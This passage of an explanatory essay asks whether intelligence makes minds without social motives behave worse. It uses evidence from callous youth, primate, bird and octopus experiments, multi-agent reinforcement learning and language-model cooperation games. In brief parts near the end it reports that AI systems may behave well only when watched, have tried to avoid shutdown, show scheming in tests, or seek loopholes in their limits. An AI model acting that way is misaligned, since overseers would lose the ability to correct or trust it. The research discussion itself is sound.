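A boy can score high on callousness and still have other social motives. He may want his friends' respect, love his mother or feel humiliated by an insult. Some of these motives could make intelligence more dangerous. If a callous boy wants to dominate others, verbal skill may help him do it, and the more intelligent narcissistic children may have behaved badly for a similar reason. A mind with no social motives would not want dominance for its own sake. So even if intelligence does make callous people more violent, it might not have that effect in such a mind.

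Most callous people also learned language, rules and habits from people with ordinary feelings, and many of those habits may persist without much guilt to support them. EVR still knew social rules after his brain injury, but he had learned them before it.

Punishment also influences behaviour. Every offender and student in these studies lived with police, courts, teachers or parents who could punish them for behaving badly, so we can't learn from the studies what callous people would do if nobody could.

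Most of the "callous" participants were not extreme either. In Myers's sample, the average callousness score was 26 out of a possible 72, and the highest was 55. Muñoz and colleagues counted a boy as highly callous if he scored above the median, so nearly half of the boys qualified.

It is also unclear how far such boys are from having no social motives, because a questionnaire score cannot be converted into a value of S. Among the boys in detention, better vocabulary went with a violence score 0.48 lower in the less callous group and 0.83 higher in the more callous group, on a scale where the average boy scored 2.3. If the less callous group had an average S of 1 and the more callous group an average of 0.7, a straight line through these two results implies that better vocabulary would go with a violence score 3.9 higher at S = 0. If the more callous group's average S was 0.4 instead, the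 increase would be 1.7. Both figures assume that the line stays straight down to zero and that the interaction was real.

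## What do other animals show about cleverness and helping?

Even the most callous people in these studies probably have some social motives, and they grew up among people with more. Species differ in their social motives much more than people do. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, bring food to infants that are not their own, while many octopuses live alone and some eat other octopuses. If intelligence by itself made animals kinder, we would expect cleverer species to be more helpful.

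### A board, a handle and fifteen primates

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species: two species of lemur, seven of monkey from the Americas, two of macaque and four of ape, including humans. The humans were children aged four to seven from Zurich kindergartens, and their teachers stayed out of the room.

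The researchers wanted to measure unprompted giving, in which an animal helps another without being begged and without gaining anything. They put a board on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal could pull the board close with a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. In practice trials, the food was near enough for the animal to hold the handle with one hand and eat with the other. In the real trials, the food was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal could only hold the board in place while another ate.

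Each group had five sessions of 70 real trials, alternating with five sessions in which the bowl was empty, to check whether the animals simply liked pulling. Burkart and colleagues scored only the last two sessions with food, because by then the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling earned them nothing. They also counted food only from individuals that pulled significantly more often when there was food to give. Groups that kept giving were then tested with a fine grid blocking the food. An animal that had been pulling to feed the others should gradually have stopped.

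Species differed widely in how often they provided food. Lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, did so in 98.6% of trials in their last session, while lion-tailed macaques never did in their last two sessions.

Burkart and colleagues compared eight explanations using a statistical score that improves with fit to the data and worsens with complexity. The table shows how much worse each explanation scored than the best one, which is listed as zero. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap of more than 10 means very little support.

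| Predictor of giving | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by animals other than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting in groups | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that regularly split and merge | 23.8 | 29.4 |

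Shared care of infants had a far stronger link with giving than any other factor. Brain size, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive ability, had a weak link with giving when they considered it alone, and primates with bigger brains tended to give less.

The correlation between intelligence and kindness is slightly positive among people but was slightly negative among these non-human primates, which shows how easily it can depend on which minds are in the sample. Bigger brains probably don't make primates less generous, though. Marmosets and tamarins have small brains and also raise their young together, and once the researchers included shared care in the analysis, brain size had no significant effect.

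The children's level of giving was less than one standard deviation from what the other primates' results predicted for a species with as much shared care as ours. Burkart and colleagues infer that our ancestors, unlike the other apes, became unusually helpful when they began to raise children together. If they are right, helpfulness is another human trait that depends on the details of primate history.

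The study also bears on premise 2, that the effect of intelligence may depend on social motives. The researchers tested whether the effect of brain size depended on shared care, a rough stand-in for the strength of those motives, and found no significant interaction. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because there were just 14 non-human species and the ones with the most shared care all had small brains. Only humans had both a large brain and a great deal of shared care.

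### Do crows and parrots fit the pattern?

Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the study (species in which others regularly help parents raise their young) belong to the marmoset and tamarin family. These species may have inherited both shared care and generosity from one ancestor, in which case they count as one example. Birds are a better place to look for independent examples, because about 15% to 25% of bird species breed cooperatively, compared with 2.5% to 3% of mammals, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025).

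In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) adapted the task for the crow family. When a bird landed on a perch, it tipped a seesaw that brought food within reach of the other birds but not itself. The researchers tested 72 birds in 11 groups. Species with two figures below had two groups.

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nests in | Food provided |
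|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonies | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territories | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territories | 70%, 0% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonies | 33% |
| Common raven | No | Territories | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territories | 16% |
| Rook | No | Colonies | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | Territories | 0%, 0% |

The two cooperative breeders gave a lot, as Burkart's result would predict. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think the species that gave less are less intelligent. Ravens, for example, can work with a partner when both get a reward, but they have shown no generosity in several other experiments. A raven may cooperate well without caring whether its partner benefits, like a selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

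However, cooperative breeding mattered mainly among females, and nesting in colonies mattered only among males. When the researchers left out one species at a time, the result for males always held, but the result for females held in only two of the eight cases. One young bird provided nearly all the food in the generous group of New Caledonian crows, and the other group had only two members. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so their 2% may reflect nervousness. The jays were wild, unlike the other birds, and may have been paying less attention.

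Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies, the two most generous species, showed no sign of generosity in a 2021 test in which helping a partner meant passing it a token. Carrion crows had also failed an earlier token test. According to Horn and colleagues, the researchers who ran it argued that the task might have been too complicated, because the birds had to understand what the tokens were worth. If so, cleverer animals can look kinder in such tests just because they understand the task.

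Studies of parrots conflict even more sharply. In an earlier experiment, African grey parrots passed tokens to partners who needed them to get food, and blue-headed macaws did not. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) tested the same two species with the seesaw in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*. This time the macaws provided food in 94% of trials and the greys in 25%. Some of the greys may have kept the others away from the food.

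The most generous parrots in that study were eclectus parrots, at 98%, and they were also the only cooperative breeders. However, some of the apparent generosity in the study may have come from clever birds serving themselves. Two of the five eclectus parrots and two galahs had worked out how to exploit the procedure. Every sixth trial offered food to the bird on the perch, and in the sessions with an empty tray, landing on the perch ended the trial. So these four birds kept stepping on and off the perch to reach their own reward sooner. Over all five sessions with food, the eclectus parrots provided it in 99% of trials, but only 49% when the two that exploited the procedure were excluded.

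### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and are broadly similar in intelligence. But chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos from different groups often travel together, groom each other and share food. According to *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025), female bonobos also cooperate with outsiders to attack males.

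Experiments on giving don't clearly support the natural explanation that bonobos have gentler motives. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave Burkart's task to 13 zoo bonobos. The adults were keen to get grapes for themselves and never provided any for the others. An adolescent and two juveniles provided eight grapes in 350 trials, or about 2%, compared with 12% for the chimpanzees in Burkart's study.

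Yet bonobos have been generous in other settings. For *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups* (2017), researchers hung a piece of apple above a bonobo from a neighbouring group. Other bonobos released the apple for these strangers, even though they had to leave a toy, cross the room, climb two metres and hang by one arm to pull out a pin. Verspeek and colleagues suspect that age explains part of the conflict between studies, because the experiments that found generous bonobos mostly used young ones.

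The evidence on chimpanzees is just as mixed. In several experiments, a chimpanzee could get food for itself alone or, just as easily, for both itself and a partner, and it generally showed no preference. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, put a button in the enclosures of three groups at a Zambian sanctuary. Pressing it released fruit juice from a fountain too far away for the presser to drink while pressing. The chimpanzees pressed more often when others could drink the juice than when it flowed where none of them could reach it, and they pressed more as the weeks went by. In about a third of cases, though, the presser then headed for the fountain, which suggests that it wanted some juice itself.

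The three groups also differed in how much they gave, with the more tolerant groups generally giving more. A result from one group may therefore be weak evidence about its species, which is a problem for Verspeek's study of a single group of bonobos and for most of the species in Burkart's study.

Bonobos are not especially peaceful within their own groups. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in rates of aggression between the species. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females. Among wild males, one comparison found more physical aggression in chimpanzees, while another found about three times as much aggression in bonobos.

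The difference in how they treat outsiders seems better supported, although there is now an exception. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in August 2024 by five bonobos on a female from another group, who lost her 52-day-old infant. A young female from the attackers' group picked the infant up, and the young female's mother later carried it and tried to nurse it, but it died the next day. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and Gareta García and colleagues think its death was a by-product of the fight.

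So two ape species of similar intelligence can treat strangers very differently. This fits the idea that conduct depends on more than intelligence, but the other factor may not be motive. Food is more plentiful and more evenly spread where bonobos live, so they have less to fight over. Zoos remove that difference, but the zoo study covered only aggression within groups.

### What is a clever animal like without a social life?

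One theory of why intelligence evolved is that animals needed it to keep track of allies and rivals. If intelligence could evolve only for that reason, every intelligent animal would come from a social species and probably have some social motives. Octopuses are the best evidence that it can also evolve in other ways. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. They use tools, find their way around, solve puzzles and sometimes play. Their relatives the squid and cuttlefish deceive rivals during courtship. But most octopuses live alone, die soon after breeding and give their young little or no care.

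In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) searched 3,933 papers for information on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Allowing for body size, species that live on or near the sea floor had larger brains than those in open water. Group-living species did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and may have had slightly smaller ones. Basava and colleagues think that rich and complicated habitats favour animals that learn by trial and error, and supply enough food to support a big brain. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) describes a related theory, in which the ancestors of octopuses lost the protection of an outer shell and had to be adaptable to survive.

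This gives some support to premise 4, that some possible minds lack the social motives. An animal can evidently become a good problem-solver without a long history of group living. It is unclear whether octopuses lack these motives, because hardly anyone has studied what they feel about each other. Burkart's task would be hard to run with octopuses because it needs a group, and they might eat each other. Researchers have recorded cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species, but they have little information about the rest. The cannibalism may also result from hunger or crowding rather than malice. Some octopuses seem to tolerate company, and observers have seen members of one genus, *Abdopus*, form pairs.

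The octopus evidence also doesn't show how intelligence affects conduct when social motives are weak. Researchers would have to compare more and less intelligent solitary animals to see which treat their own kind better, and none of these studies does that.

Such a comparison would also need a common scale of intelligence, and none exists. Brain size is a reasonable guide among primates, but it would badly underrate crows, whose much smaller brains contain about as many neurons as those of many primates. An octopus's nervous system is structured quite differently and is spread through its body. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against treating other animals as having human mental abilities in smaller amounts, as it says people often do with octopuses. The same warning applies to motives. An octopus may have social feelings that no human has, and S,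 the strength of the human social motives, would not measure them.

Natural selection also shaped all of these animals. Even a solitary octopus has drives to eat, avoid predators and mate, because animals without those drives left no descendants. Animals can therefore show how much social motives vary among evolved minds, but none resembles an agent with no evolutionary history, whose only final goal might be to count grains of sand.

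## What do artificial agents and language models show?

Natural selection gave every animal some drives, but programmers can build agents that have none of them. In reinforcement learning, a programmer rewards an agent for certain outcomes, and the agent learns by trial and error whatever behaviour brings reward. An agent rewarded only for collecting apples has no built-in empathy, guilt, concern for status or attachment. Its S in the equation for moral behaviour is therefore zero, and the slope on its intelligence is just b, which studies of people cannot isolate.

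### Agents that want only apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had pairs of agents play two simple video games. In Gathering, both agents collect apples, which grow back after a while. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a time. Hitting the rival earns no reward, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third animal. When one of them catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there.

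Each agent used a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections change during training, to choose its actions. Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of network and treated size as a rough measure of cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack.

The results differed because the larger networks were better at learning the harder skill in each game, which was harmful in one and helpful in the other. An agent can pick apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but it needs good aim to hit that rival. In the wolf game, hunting together takes coordination, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so someone who looked only at the payoffs would not have predicted the difference.

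In these agents, b was negative in one game and positive in the other. Its value evidently depends on what the situation rewards and which skills are hard to learn, although the equation uses a single number for each kind of mind. These results count against the view that intelligence without social motives is always benign or always harmful.

Two other abilities, foresight and learning, had opposite effects on defection, though both are parts of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Agents that could learn from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games, partly because experience helped them dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it.

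These agents were very simple, however. By default, their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and Leibo and colleagues say that the model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, without conscious deliberation. Extrapolating from such agents to one that can plan and understand other minds would be rash.

### What happens when programmers add guilt and envy?

A year later, another DeepMind team gave agents crude versions of two social motives. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

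uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over the other agents. The α term penalizes the agent for getting less reward than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalizes it for getting more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

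Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 6 each. With those values, guilt lowers the richest agent's score from 10 to 9.8, and envy lowers each other agent's score from 6 to 1. Because the agents collected apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues applied the formula to running totals that gave recent apples the most weight.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and if agents pick a patch bare, it never recovers. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly as a group in both games.

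Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five learned to clean regularly. A guilty agent could reduce its penalty by clearing waste, because this produced apples for the others. Envy worked best in Harvest, where agents could fine each other. A fine reduced the reward of the agent imposing it by 1 and its target's by 50. A single envious agent could deter the rest from overpicking, but the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained. Guilt did little in Harvest and envy didn't help in Cleanup, which is another reason to doubt that one number can represent all the social motives.

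In a simpler game, an agent could press a button to send its own apples to another agent. Selfish agents did not give apples away, but guilty agents sometimes did. When envious agents were given a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, they pressed it even though they gained nothing. Such motives can therefore make an agent more generous or more spiteful.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, its benefits disappeared. Guilt seems to have worked partly by immediately penalising agents for behaviour whose long-term harm they were bad at learning about. If so, guilt might matter less to an agent with better foresight, which would make the interaction negative in this game, rather than positive as in the interacting model. However, an agent with better foresight might also see that it could profit by letting others do the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues did not vary network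 size, and Leibo and colleagues did not vary motives. An experiment that varied both could estimate b, c and d directly, though only for the agents and games it tested.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that selfish agents that learn independently still fail in Cleanup, in Harvest and in a game where some agents must sacrifice reward to pull a lever so that others can leave a room. The paper's solution looks a little like empathy. Each agent uses what it has learned about its own rewards to estimate how well others are doing, then counts that estimate as part of its own reward or uses it to adjust its learning. An agent will misjudge what its neighbour wants if the two want different things.

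Other researchers have tried to get cooperation without giving agents any concern for each other. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) leaves rewards unchanged and has an agent build a model of its opponent. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained self-interested agents against many different partners. The agents learned to adapt to a partner during a game, and this led them to cooperate. So empathy and guilt are not necessary for cooperation, but these agents depend on partners whose behaviour changes in response to their own. These studies provide no evidence about how a selfish agent would treat someone who could neither help nor harm it.

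### Why do people behave well when nobody is watching?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that a brain signal he calls Approval Reward plays a large part in shaping human motives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes the human brain as running its own form of reinforcement learning, with innate rewards for things like eating when hungry and penalties for things like pain. Approval Reward is one of these innate signals. When a man and his friend Zoe are paying attention to each other, he feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset, so he comes to want her to like him and to like what he does.

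In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces this signal to a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two regions deep in the brain. The circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether another person seems like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |
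| Thinking about you | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward roughly matches empathy, while Approval Reward covers concern for status and probably much of guilt. Byrnes thinks love depends on other circuits, so attachment is largely separate from both.

Byrnes has to explain how approval can matter when nobody is there to give it, and he uses a spider as an example. Genes can build a brain that detects a spider in view and sends a penalty, but they can't directly detect a spider that someone only believes is nearby. If only the sight of a spider triggered the penalty, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain also learns to trigger the innate signal from related thoughts. In the same way, the man can feel ashamed just by imagining what Zoe would think of him.

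Most artificial agents don't work like this. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them. Such a robot would have no reason to obey when it was sure nobody could tell.

Sympathy alone may not be enough to prevent this kind of behaviour. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to look away as well as a reason to help. This fits the finding across 20 countries that some people would rather not learn how their choices affect a stranger. Byrnes suggests that people often help anyway, partly because they like to see themselves as people others would admire.

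The theory is still speculative. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes tries to explain how an innate circuit could respond to an insult when each person has to learn what counts as an insult. He combines findings about several brain regions into what he calls a sketch. The theory fits the evidence that people's shame closely follows what their neighbours would condemn, but that evidence would also fit theories in which people simply learn which acts will lose them friends.

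### Would an artificial mind have Approval Reward?

According to Byrnes, language models reproduce some of the behaviour that Approval Reward causes in people, because they learn by imitating people. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side, because he does not expect language models to develop into AI with fully general human abilities.

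He is much more confident that powerful agents built mainly through reinforcement learning will lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The guilt that Hughes and colleagues added differs from Approval Reward because it depends on how many apples each agent has, not on what anyone thinks. Similarly, almost all reward functions in the research literature respond to an agent's actions and their results but not to its thoughts.

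Byrnes thinks that an ideal utility maximiser, an agent that always picks whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences, has no room for Approval Reward. People often want to have different desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, and Byrnes thinks these wishes come mostly from imagining what friends and role models would admire. A utility maximiser would judge a desire only by its effects, so, like Dung's footballer, it would have no reason to want a different goal.

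If Byrnes is right, reward-trained agents are a realistic example of premise 4, and engineers would by default build the kind of artificial mind that Bostrom says is possible, one that does not care about its reputation. Byrnes also expects such agents to be ruthless. The experiments with apples and wolves only partly support this prediction, since some selfish agents learned to cooperate when cooperating earned them more reward.

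### Should AI have maternal instincts?

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI another kind of social motive, maternal instincts, so that it would go on caring about people after it became more intelligent than they are. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI technically.

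Several other AI researchers and executives disagreed with Hinton. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that developers should aim for AI that protects human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly the chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to aim for cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, regarded Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants to design AI systems that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

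Li's concern about agency seems to be a serious problem for Hinton's analogy. A good mother takes her toddler's distress seriously but often overrules what the toddler wants. A baby also controls its mother only in a limited sense, by crying until she works out what is wrong.

The primate experiments suggest another difficulty, because they linked generosity to infant care by animals other than the mother. Maternal feeling is usually for particular infants and doesn't automatically extend to anyone else, so developers would have to make an AI feel it towards people in general. This would be a new motive, and we have no record of how intelligent minds with this motive behave.

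### Does reasoning make language models selfish?

Language models may have acquired something like human motives from human writing. They also let researchers easily vary one part of intelligence, because developers have trained some of them, called reasoning models, to work through a problem in steps before answering.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from their own contribution. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own points.

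OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it reason through five or six steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers, again running 100 trials per model in each game. The figures are the share of trials in which a model cooperated.

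| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning also affected how much groups earned. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

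These comparisons don't clearly show that reasoning makes the models selfish. OpenAI may have changed much more than reasoning between GPT-4o and o1. When Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, cooperation hardly fell with reasoning on. Cooperation did fall within GPT-4o, but the model had generated the reasoning steps it was to follow, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Part of that fall may therefore come from instructions that assumed a selfish goal.

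In the ten-round games, Li and Shirado also did not tell the models at the start that more rounds would follow. The intelligent people who cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas knew that another round was likely. A model without that information has less reason to cooperate, however well it reasons.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer public goods game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Players also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. The instructions did not mention any goal or suggest that players should cooperate.

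The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributing the most. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design averaged 18.3.

Yet one reasoning model seems to have become more generous when it reasoned more. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the evidence of a rise is weak. But it is at least as relevant as a comparison between two different models, and it goes against the paper's title.

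Some of the ordinary models may also have been generous by mistake. In one round, Llama's output said that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. If all seven players are in one group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one contributed, so this reasoning is wrong unless rewards and punishments offset the loss. If a model corrects this mistake and stops contributing, its calculation has improved, but its motives may not have changed.

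### What do newer models do?

When researchers repeated these tests on newer models in 2026, the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models had largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the games were played once, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same pattern for nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that ordinary models now behave like reasoning models because developers train them on text that reasoning models wrote.

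Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects under this instruction is doing what it was asked, so we can't learn much from the result about what it would do without the instruction.

The same models cooperated much more when the rules made cooperation serve their own interests. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from everyone defecting and 100 is the payoff from everyone cooperating, the average without such rules was 7. It rose to 59 when two models played each other repeatedly and to 80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other for certain choices. Letting models see a new partner's past behaviour produced averages of only 23 to 32.

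Models that aren't told to be selfish differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models were about equally good at games that call for coordination or strategic thinking, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning did.

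Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took part in both studies. In Affonso's study, Claude cooperated about 70% of the time and Gemini about 57%, but both hardly ever cooperated in the one-shot games run by Tewolde and colleagues. Affonso's games were repeated and his prompts described the rules without setting a goal, so either difference could explain the gap. The last round of a repeated game helps separate these explanations, because cooperating can no longer affect later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth.

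On this evidence, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated because it expected something in return, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have cooperated for some other reason. Affonso also allows that Claude may not have applied the logic of the last round. He tested each frontier model only once in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Newer reasoning models seem to respond more sharply to how others treat them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an extortionate one. When cooperation was the best choice whatever the partner did, these models always cooperated, but older models without reasoning did not. The older models apparently did not always understand the game, so their cooperation in other games is weak evidence of generous motives.

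Selfish calculation can't explain every failure to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models worked on tasks where an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. o3's private reasoning often mentioned leverage and bargaining, as though it were negotiating. Across all eight models, capability had almost no relation to cooperation (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

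Reasoning reduced cooperation in several models from 2024 and early 2025, but this isn't a general rule. Reasoning seems mainly to help a model work out which choice serves the goal it has taken on, whether that goal comes from its instructions or its training. This is close to what we would expect from premise 2.

### Does human-like behaviour come from human-like motives?

A model that shares its points in a game might have something like kindness, or it might be reproducing what kind people write. We can't tell which from its behaviour in a familiar game, but unusual details sometimes help. The groups of Llama players in *Corrupted by Reasoning* contributed about as much as people did, but they enforced cooperation differently. People punished each other 1.66 times as often as they rewarded each other, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues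 question whether the models understand deterrence at all.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that some models cooperated more when they learned that the other player was similar to them. But Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, at 70%, when the stated similarity was 80%, and its cooperation fell to zero as the similarity rose further. Neither loyalty to one's own kind nor a calculation that a near-copy will probably make the same choice explains this pattern, because both should make cooperation increase with similarity.

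The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, gives several reasons to think that language models could acquire fairly human-like motives. One is that a language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and harm, so later training can build on those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of genes. A model may understand honesty and harm without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning these concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

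He also points out that when models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding a shutdown. He criticises people who treat every strange incident as evidence that models are alien but ignore the far more common cases of models behaving sensibly. Still, he finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look quite strange if we understood them properly. He gets that impression from some of the private reasoning that researchers have recorded in tests for scheming.

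Carlsmith mainly argues that an AI's motives can be safe without being very human. If developers were building an AI to rule the world, small flaws in its values could be disastrous. He thinks they should instead build AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power. He compares this to software that classifies pictures. Altered images that would not fool a person can fool the software, but it is still dependable enough to use.

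In the equation for moral behaviour, this means raising the baseline, a, without raising S. Training might give a mind a firm aversion to certain actions even if it felt no empathy or guilt. If so, we could not predict that an AI would behave badly just from knowing that it lacks the social motives. However, Carlsmith accepts a standard objection that an AI that also had long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan its aversions did not cover, and that a more intelligent AI would be better at finding one. He also thinks that relying on strange motives in AI smarter than people is extremely dangerous, although it might work.

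The practical question, then, is whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. People who feel guilty about lying usually feel guilty even about a kind of lie they have never told before. Anthropic has tested whether training can have similarly broad effects. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice differs greatly from acting. Stories about AI behaving well also helped, as did documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits.

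This suggests that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, and that it learns this better from reasons and examples than from practice on the test. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a person were honest in only a few kinds of conversation, we would probably think they were following rules rather than caring about the truth. The evidence so far fits the view that some training produces broad dispositions that function partly as motives, while much of it produces habits.

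### What do all language models share?

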